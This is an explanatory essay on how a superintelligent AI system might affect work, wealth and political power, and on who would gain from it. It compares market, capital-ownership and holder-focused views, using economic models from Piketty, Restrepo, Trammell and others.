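# Who gains from a superintelligent system: its effects on work, wealth and political power, and the problem of sharing its benefits

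## What alignment leaves undecided

A superintelligent system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms the most capable people at practically all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of this kind in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), requiring that such an intellect vastly outdo the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but they do not qualify either, because they are not unified enough to count as one intellect. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

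The *holder* of a superintelligent system is the person, company, state or group that controls it and decides who may use it. *Alignment* means that an AI system reliably does what someone intends it to do. Much research on the dangers of advanced AI is about how to achieve alignment, because a powerful system with the wrong aims could do enormous harm. Even if that research succeeds, it will remain an open question whose intentions the system should carry out.

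### How close AI is in late 2026

There is no agreed test for when AI becomes superintelligent, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* still described such systems as hypothetical in November 2026. But AI capability has risen fast. In December 2024 the model o3 began to solve the hardest problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, whereas four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line.

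On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Business Today reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A day later, two organisations that had reviewed the code said they were confident that it was correct.

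The proof is strong evidence of ability in one field but weaker evidence of superintelligence. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The result was roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for a solution, it requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer can check every step in few other kinds of work, and AI systems still make basic errors in longer projects.

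Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, nevertheless thinks that a lack of intelligence no longer holds the models back. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) reported Wang's view that the remaining gaps are in specialist know-how, infrastructure and experimentation. Wang has a stake in that forecast, but we can ask what would follow if he were right without accepting that he is.

### Why obedience does not settle who gains

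Even if a superintelligent system does exactly what its holder intends, this alignment does not settle who receives the income, who may use the system, or who can refuse or overrule the holder. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that such a system could have the aim of serving humanity or of serving one particular human, with no urge to rebel in either case. Alignment therefore puts the holder's aims into effect, whatever they are. Because the system does most intellectual work better than people, the holder needs few employees, and money that would have paid their wages can go elsewhere. The system runs on *compute*, the chips and data centres that AI needs, and whoever controls the compute can decide who uses the system. A holder who needs few people also has less to fear from their refusal to cooperate.

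Bostrom distinguished technical failure from the danger that a system's creators might choose to make it serve only themselves, in which case the engineering would have worked. In his best-known example of technical failure, a well-meaning team makes a mistake and builds a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

Much depends on who holds the superintelligent system. In an imagined case, the system designs a drug for heart failure, runs the plants that make it, and handles the contracts and accounts. A course of treatment costs 20 dollars to make, and patients or their insurers would pay 1,000.

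The drug is equally good whoever holds the system. If a company holds it, the company can charge close to 1,000 dollars, and most of the difference between price and cost goes to its shareholders. An ordinary drug company would pay much of that money to chemists, sales staff and factory workers, but this one employs hardly anyone. A government could charge the same price and spend the proceeds on schools or on a palace for its leaders, or it could give the drug away. A body open to everyone on Earth might sell at cost or pay each member an equal dividend, and its members would have to agree on which.

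Access is a separate issue, and it applies to the system as well as the drug. The company may sell pills to anyone who pays and still refuse to let a rival laboratory use the system that designed them. A government may serve its own citizens first and offer the system to allies as a reward. In the open body, every member has a claim to use the system, but compute is limited, so the members need a rule for who goes first. A state could also share income widely without sharing access, by paying everyone a dividend but letting none of them use the system. Sam Altman (2026), chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* that giving everyone access is not enough, and that democratic processes should also shape the key decisions about AI.

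Now suppose that the holder refuses to supply the drug to a region whose newspapers have criticised it. In an ordinary firm, a chemist could resign, a clerk could leak the order and a driver could deliver the boxes anyway. Here the system does all of those jobs, and it complies. Shareholders or a court might still stop the company. Voters and judges might stop the government, but only if officials carry out their decisions, which is less certain when the same system has replaced the officials. Amodei argues similarly that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. A majority of the open body's members could also cut off the region completely, unless the rules give minorities a veto.

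OpenAI's present structure shows that the right to a share of a company's income can be separate from the power to overrule its decisions. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Fortune (2026) described this as the Foundation ceding 74% of control, while OpenAI stated in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the for-profit business. The two accounts differ because a stake gives its owner a share of the profits, while control depends on who can appoint and dismiss those in charge.

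One reply to the whole argument is that engineers could align the system with the law, or with humanity at large, so that it would refuse some of its holder's orders. Bostrom wanted something similar, a system with philanthropic aims that would give at least all humans a significant share of its benefits. Such a design would limit what a holder could do, but it would also move the choice earlier, because somebody has to write the aims, decide which laws count and keep the power to change both. Bostrom left open how the system should divide its goodwill among people. Some would let the system itself make such decisions. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, opposes this.

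### The economic terms

*Capital* is everything productive other than human labour. In a bakery, it is the ovens, the shop and the delivery van. Suppose the bakery earns 100 dollars a day after paying for flour and power, and 60 goes to the bakers and 40 to the owner. The *labour share* of income is then 60% and the *capital share* is 40%.

Suppose the owner buys two more ovens but keeps the same bakers. There are too few bakers to fill four ovens, so income rises only to 120 dollars, and each oven now earns 8 dollars instead of 20. Capital's share is 32 dollars out of 120, or about 27%. Economists call ovens and bakers *gross complements*, meaning that accumulating one lowers its share of income.

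Machines that turn flour into bread without a baker behave differently. If the bakery starts with two of these and buys two more, each can still earn 20 dollars. Income rises to 140 dollars, wages stay at 60, and the capital share climbs from 40% to 57%. These machines and the bakers are *gross substitutes*, because accumulating one raises its share of income. The bakers' share falls even though their wages don't, so a falling labour share does not by itself prove that wages are falling. Amodei suspects that AI will be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology. The extreme case is *full automation*, in which machines can do every task that production needs.

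The labour and capital shares describe payments to work and to property, but not how widely the property is owned. For that, economists often use the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. If ten guests share a cake equally, the coefficient is 0. If five of them split it evenly and the other five get none, it is 0.5. If one guest eats it all, it is 0.9, and it would be closer to 1 with more guests. The coefficient is the average difference between the slices of two guests picked at random (the same guest may be picked twice), divided by twice the average slice.

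### The common good principle and the companies' promise

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned his 2003 warning into a "common good principle". It holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and that it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the discussion of collaboration that ends with this principle. Projects in a race have reason to skimp on safety, and collaboration would ease that pressure and make a fair outcome more likely. Bostrom thought that sharing might be easier to agree on than people expect, because an extra million means little to someone who already has a billion, though he allowed that this could change if money could buy additional years of life. He also wanted people to commit to sharing early, while nobody knows who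 stands to gain most.

A member of the reading group objected that everyone would favour the principle beforehand, but whoever then pulled ahead would be unlikely to share the benefits, least of all with rivals or enemies. On this view, the only thing that would help is an early collaboration too entangled for any party to leave. The objection casts doubt on whether stating the principle would bind anyone, but not on the principle as a moral claim.

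Similar statements have multiplied since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published its *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) alongside a warning that early access to superior decision-making tools could make the rich super-rich and help dictators stay in power. In its Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", made it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and promised to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". Fortune counted six changes to the mission's wording in nine annual tax filings. The last change removed every reference to safety but kept the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both also published policy proposals, including OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

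A promise to benefit everyone is compatible with very different arrangements. The company in the heart-drug case could claim to keep that promise by selling the pills cheaply worldwide, even if its shareholders took all the profit and nobody outside the company could question its decisions. The researcher Cullen O'Keefe started from the common good principle and developed a plan under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. In a 2019 talk on the plan, he said that it dealt with the benefits of AGI but not with who should control the technology.

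### The main views

People who trust markets expect competition among developers to spread the gains, so that even people who never owned a share in an AI company get better medicine and cheaper services. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) makes part of this case, arguing that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

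Others think ownership will determine who gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) argues that income could shift from workers to shareholders unless someone intervenes, because automation raises the return to capital and a small minority owns most of it.

Another worry is that the public may lose *political leverage*, the ability to make those in power take account of a group because of what it can withhold or inflict. Workers can strike and soldiers can disobey, but those threats matter little once machines do the work. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture whose author speaks only for himself, describes companies that run almost without human labour and a public that loses economic power and then political power, perhaps to a few extraordinarily rich people.

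The remaining view is that who holds the system matters most. Altman sees a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and a decentralised world in which people at large hold the power, and he prefers the second. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead, and doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to either companies or governments.

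## The view that markets and growth will spread the gains

People who expect markets to spread the gains from AI often point to farming. In the 18th century, 80% to 90% of American workers were farmers, and now fewer than 2% are. Yet real income per worker in the United States is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. A farm labourer who foresaw the combine harvester might instead have expected it to impoverish people like him and enrich its owners. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues from this history that automation can destroy most of the jobs in an economy and still leave workers better off in the long run.

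Farm machines left people plenty of other work to do, but a superintelligent system might not. Anyone who expects markets to spread the gains therefore has to show either that some essential work would still need people, or that people could earn a living beside machines that did everything better.

### Essential work that still needs people

A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm gate, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about 4 dollars. Most of the difference pays for steps that still take a lot of human work, such as transport, packaging and stocking shelves. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*. When some kinds of work become much more productive and others do not, the others become relatively expensive and take a growing share of spending. Restaurant staff are only a little more productive than they were decades ago, and Americans now spend several times more on restaurant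 meals than on computers.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another, is well below one.

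A version with two tasks shows why this could be good for workers. Let M be the amount of work that machines do and H the amount that people do, and let output Y follow the rule 1/Y = 1/M + 1/H, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half. If M and H are both 10, output is 5, and a competitive market pays half of it to workers and half to the owners of the machines. If better machines raise M to 90, output rises only to 9, and it could not exceed 10 however much work machines did, because the amount of human work is fixed at 10. But workers' share rises from 50% to 90%, and their income more than triples, from 2.5 to 8.1.

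Weak links may also explain why computers have not transformed economic growth. A desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%.

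All of this depends on humans continuing to do the tasks that are weak links. When Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model became infinite around 2060, once machines had taken over the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. A superintelligent system with capable robots would be closer to the second simulation, so the first is weak evidence about how such a system would affect wages.

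A task left to humans can be essential to production and still pay badly if almost anyone can do it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), as summarised by the economist Alex Imas in *What will be scarce?*, argues that pay depends on whether machines take over the simpler or the harder tasks in a job. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work needed more expertise, so fewer people qualified and wages rose. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks in warehouses, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay.

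AI Frontiers argues that workers are better off if AI far outperforms them at the work it takes over. A machine that is only slightly better than a person takes the job without making the product much cheaper, and the money that once paid wages is spent on machines.

### Falling prices and slow adoption

If several companies in the heart-drug example had comparable systems, any of them could win customers by charging 500 dollars instead of 1,000, and another could then charge 300. Competition could bring the price down to not far above the 20 dollars a treatment costs to make. Patients would then gain much more than the companies, without anyone having to tax the companies or persuade them to be generous.

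Prices for AI have fallen fast. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of machine intelligence had dropped roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their study in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*. But the drug price falls only if rivals can get a comparable system. A holder far ahead of everyone else could keep charging 1,000 dollars.

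Competition that lowers the price of AI helps its users but can hurt the workers who compete with it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, modelled an economy with three kinds of worker. In the model, as AI improves, the wages of workers it can replace fall in absolute terms, because they compete with AI on price. The wages of engineers and others who help to build AI grow faster than the economy. Pay for workers whom AI does not replace, such as nurses, rises in line with total output. A monopolist would sell less AI at a higher price, so AI would displace fewer workers and wages would be less unequal, but the economy would produce less.

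Some people think society will have time to deal with such losses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow enough for institutions to adjust. Electricity is the usual precedent. Thomas Edison's experiments with electric lighting began in the 1870s, and electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and city life. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quoted a description of the electric factory as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

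Change that is slow across a whole economy can still be sudden for particular workers. Threshing machines spread quickly through parts of England before 1830 and took away winter work that farm labourers relied on. The labourers rioted, burned buildings and broke the machines, though there was little unrest where other jobs were available. A superintelligent system might also spread faster than electricity did, since it could do much of the planning and redesign that delayed factories' switch to electric power. Construction, permits and changes in the law would still slow its spread.

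### Working beside a better worker

Suppose AI outperforms people at every task, including the weak links. The blogger Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) that people might still have well-paid jobs. He relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker should do the task that requires giving up the least value from other work.

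In his example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a one-hour medical appointment worth 1,000 dollars or electrical engineering worth 2,000 dollars. A human doctor's appointment is worth 200 dollars. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does nothing, the total is 1,000 dollars. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is 2,200 dollars. So it pays to employ the doctor even though the AI is five times better at her job.

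The doctor has work because compute is scarce. With twice as much compute, the AI could do the engineering and see the patient too. Smith replies that a richer society would find new and more valuable uses for the extra compute, so using it for an appointment would always mean giving up something better.

Comparative advantage explains why people and machines can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of a doctor's work costs 50 cents. Patients can then buy an hour of equally good care for that price, so no one will pay the doctor more. She earns at most 5 dollars for a ten-hour day. If food and rent cost 20 dollars a day, she cannot live on her earnings, even though she has a comparative advantage and every patient she treats frees some compute for other uses.

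Smith's 2,000 dollars and this 50 cents are both prices for the compute that would replace an hour of work, and much of the disagreement is about which is more realistic. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* adds that an employer must gain more from hiring people than it costs to work with them. Chimpanzees could do some useful things, but training them costs more than their work is worth. Even so, the paper argues that permanent mass unemployment gets too much attention, and that full employment at extremely low wages is also possible.

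Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after the car arrived, people found better uses for the urban land and human effort that horses needed, and the horse population collapsed. Smith accepts that something similar could happen to people if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food. He thinks most governments would prevent this, and in 2026 he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. His optimistic case therefore relies partly on government.

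### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in the long run if AI could do every kind of work, including physical and social work, given enough compute. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of compute are paid what the last unit of labor or compute adds to output, and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output.

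Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, and otherwise its price rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. For instance, if people alone produced energy, it would soon become scarce relative to the growing supply of compute, and so valuable that using compute to produce it would be profitable. The same applies to every other bottleneck. People may still do this work alongside machines, and they may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

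After that, human work no longer limits growth, and compute and labour add together. In the simplest version of the model, in which all work is bottleneck work, output is Y = A × (Q + H). Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute needed to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose A is 1 dollar and both Q and H are 100 units. Output is 200 dollars, and workers receive half. If Q grows to 9,900 while H stays the same, output is 10,000 dollars. Workers still receive 100 dollars, but that is now 1% of income. As compute keeps growing, labour's share of income approaches zero.

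An individual's wage equals the value of the compute that their work saves. Someone whose hour of work would take 20 units of compute to replicate earns the value of those 20 units. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate the work. The survival of a job therefore doesn't show that it pays well, since people may still do it only because they cost less than machines.

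Restrepo also concludes that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If the AI economy paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output, but a competitive economy would already have made every such improvement. The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If farmland is also scarce, workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own the land as well as their labour, though this second point may reassure landowners more than tenants.

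His result covers workers as a group, so individuals could still lose. If compute limits automation, change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and the limit is better algorithms, each breakthrough lets machines take over a task immediately. Workers with a particular skill then see their pay drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only they could do.

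### What a wage of 50 cents would mean

Defenders of the market view can accept the ceiling on wages and still deny that it would make people poor. One reason is that the price of compute depends on what else it could be used to produce. The economist Philip Trammell considers a robot that does a person's job for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could produce that much, buyers would compete for it and its price would rise, so cheap electricity today does not show that the robot would be cheap once everyone wanted one.

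Wages could still fall for other reasons. If land and natural resources are limited, more robots would leave less of them for each worker to use. Trammell thinks this effect is weak in an economy like today's, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources, but a superintelligent system could make the economy very different. Investors might also stop buying tools that help workers. In the bakery example, they could put all their money into bakeries that need no bakers, leaving the remaining bakers with fewer ovens.

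Defenders also point out that the value of a wage is how much it can buy. AI Frontiers gives the example of a shoemaker who has to compete with machines. The price of shoes falls and the shoemaker earns less, but machines make everything else cheaper too, so an hour of shoemaking could buy more than before. Restrepo measures wages in goods, so his claim that total wages would not fall could hold even with a wage of 50 cents, if prices fall far enough.

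Not everything would become cheaper, though. Suppose a worker earns 20 dollars an hour and spends 10 dollars a day on rent and 10 on other goods. AI then cuts the wage to 50 cents an hour and the cost of the other goods to 10 cents a day. The worker can now pay for those goods with 12 minutes of work instead of 30. But if land is scarce and the rent is still 10 dollars, paying for a day's rent takes 20 hours of work.

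A third reply is that people will always want some things from other people. Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", including teaching, care, hospitality and crafts, where part of the value comes from the person providing the service. In an experiment where customers bid for art prints, making a print exclusive raised the value of human-made work by 44% but AI-generated work by only 21%. Richer American households also spend disproportionately more on things such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

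This evidence suggests that the preference is real, but not that it could support most of the workforce. Imas claims only that the labour share would not shrink to zero. He also worries about developing countries that depend on exporting commodities to rich ones.

Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive much better machines. He asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. His ceiling on wages assumes that enough compute can substitute for a person. It does not apply when someone wants to hear a friend sing at a wedding, because no amount of compute can replace the friend.

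Trammell thinks wages could stay high or even rise after full automation, but still expects most people's income to eventually come from investments or redistribution.

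## The view that ownership of capital will decide who gains

If nearly all income came from investments, about a quarter of Americans would receive none of it, because they have no wealth or owe more than they own.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would make inequality extreme unless governments redistributed wealth on a very large scale. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that inequality tends to increase from one generation to the next until a war or another shock reduces it. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. They make no claim about when that future will arrive.

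### Piketty's argument and its critics

Piketty's best-known formula is r > g, meaning that the rate of return on capital, r, is higher than the economy's growth rate, g. Suppose a fortune earns 5% a year while the economy grows by 2%. If the heirs spend a fifth of the income and reinvest the rest, the fortune grows by 4% a year and doubles relative to the economy in about 36 years. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, adds that r > g accounts for very concentrated wealth only if the rich also save more of their income than the poor or earn higher returns. One of his examples of unequal returns is American university endowments. From 1980 to 2010, larger endowments tended to earn higher returns, partly because large funds can hire better managers.

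Large fortunes make incomes much more unequal only if a large share of national income goes to capital. Two firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because income from carrots is such a small part of the total. Piketty thought that capital's share of income tends to rise as capital accumulates, which would mean that capital and labour are gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that the two have been gross complements, like a bakery's ovens and bakers.

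The evidence that capital does not easily replace labour is fairly strong. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and reached the same conclusion, at least for the United States. The kinds of inventions people pursue also support it. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Inventors instead mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is what the economy lacks.

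Piketty's evidence came mainly from Britain and France. In the middle of the 20th century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income was also lower. If capital and labour were complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share.

The economist Matthew Rognlie answered in 2014 that the pattern depends on how one measures capital. Houses count as capital, but they need hardly any labour to be useful, so they are poor evidence on whether machines can replace workers. Depreciation also matters, because a machine that earns 15 dollars in a year but loses 10 dollars in value leaves its owner only 5 dollars better off. According to Trammell and Patel, Rognlie found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and for changes in the price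 of capital goods, as one would expect if capital and labour are complements.

### What happens to the capital share as capital accumulates

Economists often describe production with a formula that can represent both complements and substitutes:

Y = [aK^t + (1 − a)L^t]^(1/t)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight of capital is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and t, which cannot exceed 1, measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The formula has a *constant elasticity of substitution*, equal to 1/(1 − t).

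In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output. Calculus gives this as aK^(t−1) × Y^(1−t). Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital, aK^t × Y^(1−t). The same steps give the total income of labour, (1 − a)L^t × Y^(1−t). Dividing the first total by the second removes Y:

capital income / labour income = (a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)^t

As capital per worker grows, the ratio falls if t is negative and rises if t is positive. Suppose capital starts with 35% of income, a ratio of 35/65, or about 0.54, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If t is −1, the ratio falls to 0.0054 and capital's share to about 0.5%. If t is 0.5, the ratio rises to 5.4 and capital's share to about 84%.

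| After capital per worker grows a hundredfold | Complements (t = −1) | Substitutes (t = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 0.5% | 84% |
| Output per worker | 1.5 times the starting level | 17 times |
| Wage | 2.3 times | 4.2 times |
| Return on a unit of capital | 0.02% of the starting level | 42% |

Wages rise in both cases, but they rise more in the right-hand column, where capital and labour are substitutes, even though workers there receive a much smaller share of a much larger total. The left-hand column is unrealistic as a forecast, because investors would stop buying machines long before the return fell so low.

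Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to move the economy from the left-hand column towards the right-hand one, because robots that can operate, repair and build other robots remain useful as their numbers grow.

### Who owns the capital

The Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

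Trammell and Patel expect incomes to become even more unequal than that, because rich and poor people own different things. Company shares are likely to gain most from automation. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. The coefficient for these shares is over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

Young AI companies may gain even more, but many of them are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares on a stock exchange. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. One reason for the increase is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology it keeps secret. Large investors can examine the technology before they buy, but small investors cannot. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares, which gives the firm less reason to sell to them.

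Trammell has since played down this point. In a 2026 conversation with Patel and Imas, he said that, leaving out tiny companies, private companies still account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and guessed that investing would become easier for ordinary people.

Many poorer households own part of a house, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. But a cheap house is poorly suited to earning money from automation, because it does not help anyone make chips, robots or energy. The median American house costs about 411,000 dollars, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, neither of which a robot factory needs. Very rich people might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but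 probably not the price of an ordinary house near Kansas City.

A house still protects its owners from rising rents, which could be valuable if land became scarce. But an owner who lost a job would also need money for food, repairs and property tax, which the house would not provide.

### How the gap could keep growing

Unequal ownership does not by itself make inequality increase. If everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses such a future, in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and the distribution of wealth does not change. Trammell and Patel suggest, as an illustration, that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle at 0.95.

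The gap can keep growing only if some people save more than others or earn more on their savings. Suppose two families each start with 100,000 dollars and earn 20% a year on their capital. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The other saves 60%, so its wealth grows by 12%. After 50 years, the first family has about 393 million dollars and the second about 29 million, which makes the first about 14 times richer. At the start, the first family spends 2,000 dollars a year and the second 8,000, and it takes about 27 years for the first family's spending to overtake the second's.

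A third family that starts with nothing and earns no wage still has nothing after 50 years.

In an economy that needs workers, the first family's saving would partly offset the inequality it creates, because more machines would lower the return on capital and raise wages. The example assumes that the return stays at 20% however much the families save, which is possible only if machines no longer need many people to work with them.

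Fortunes have also broken up when new companies overtook old ones and made their founders rich, and when heirs squandered what they inherited. Trammell and Patel think both could become less common. The founders of new companies might be AI systems that existing owners hold as capital, and families already use trusts to stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly. Dividing a fortune among children would also do less to break it up. If four children each inherited a quarter and it grew by 18% a year, each share would be as large as the original fortune in less than nine years.

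Very high returns could also help people who start with nothing, if they receive some income to save. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical economy in which capital grows a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of 50,000 dollars. Someone who invests half of it has 25 million dollars a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment. Such payments would let poor people become owners of capital, but large gaps in wealth could open among them too.

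### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income to 70% or 80%. He objects that Trammell and Patel jump from there to almost 100%, which requires much stronger assumptions. Savers keep adding machines only while the return covers the value that machines lose each year plus the reward savers want for waiting. If the return falls below that level, capital stops accumulating and its share stops rising.

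The formula with t at 0.5 shows how this could happen. As capital per worker grows without limit, the return falls towards a floor at 35% of its starting level. If capital earned 12% a year at the start, the floor is about 4%. Suppose machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want 3% for waiting, so new capital must earn at least 8% to be worth adding. Accumulation then stops when capital per worker reaches about four times its starting level, and capital's share of income settles at a little over half.

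Albrecht adds that fast progress raises the return capital must earn, because new machines make old ones obsolete. He thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If investors also need 3% a year to compensate them for waiting, capital would have to keep earning more than 33% a year, however much of it there was.

But the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones more productive. In the same example, machines that did ten times as much work for the same price would raise the floor from about 4% to 42%, which exceeds even Albrecht's higher hurdle. So his argument shows that easy substitution alone does not imply a labour share of zero, but it gives little reason to expect any particular level above zero.

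Incomes could also be extremely unequal without reaching that endpoint. If everyone earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient for income would equal capital's share of income multiplied by the Gini coefficient for capital. If capital's share were 70% and capital were as concentrated as stocks are now, the coefficient for income would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, the same as South Africa's record. It would be higher still if people with more capital also earned higher wages, as they often do. Albrecht's objection therefore casts more doubt on inequality growing without limit than on inequality becoming very high.

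The preference for human services that Imas describes is another reason to doubt that labour's share would vanish. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a weak preference of this kind could have a large effect. He imagines someone whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human performance, such as live music. Goods can never provide this person with more than 10 units of satisfaction, or performances with more than 1, however much of either they have.

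Suppose the supply of performances stays fixed at 1 unit. With 1 unit of machine-made goods, people spend about 9% of their money on performances. With 5 units they spend 52%, and with 10 units they spend 99%. Extra goods become worthless so quickly that total spending on machine-made goods collapses, and nearly all income goes to performers.

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines would also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept introducing new drinks.

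Human services also take up customers' time, so someone who would rather spend the evening on much better machine-made entertainment will skip even a free concert. A few people may also never feel that they have enough capital. If they keep reinvesting while everyone else spends, they will eventually own most of the wealth, and what they buy will determine where most income goes. In their conversation, Imas replied that rich industrialists have historically ended up spending their fortunes, often on libraries and other public gifts. But he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth in this way.

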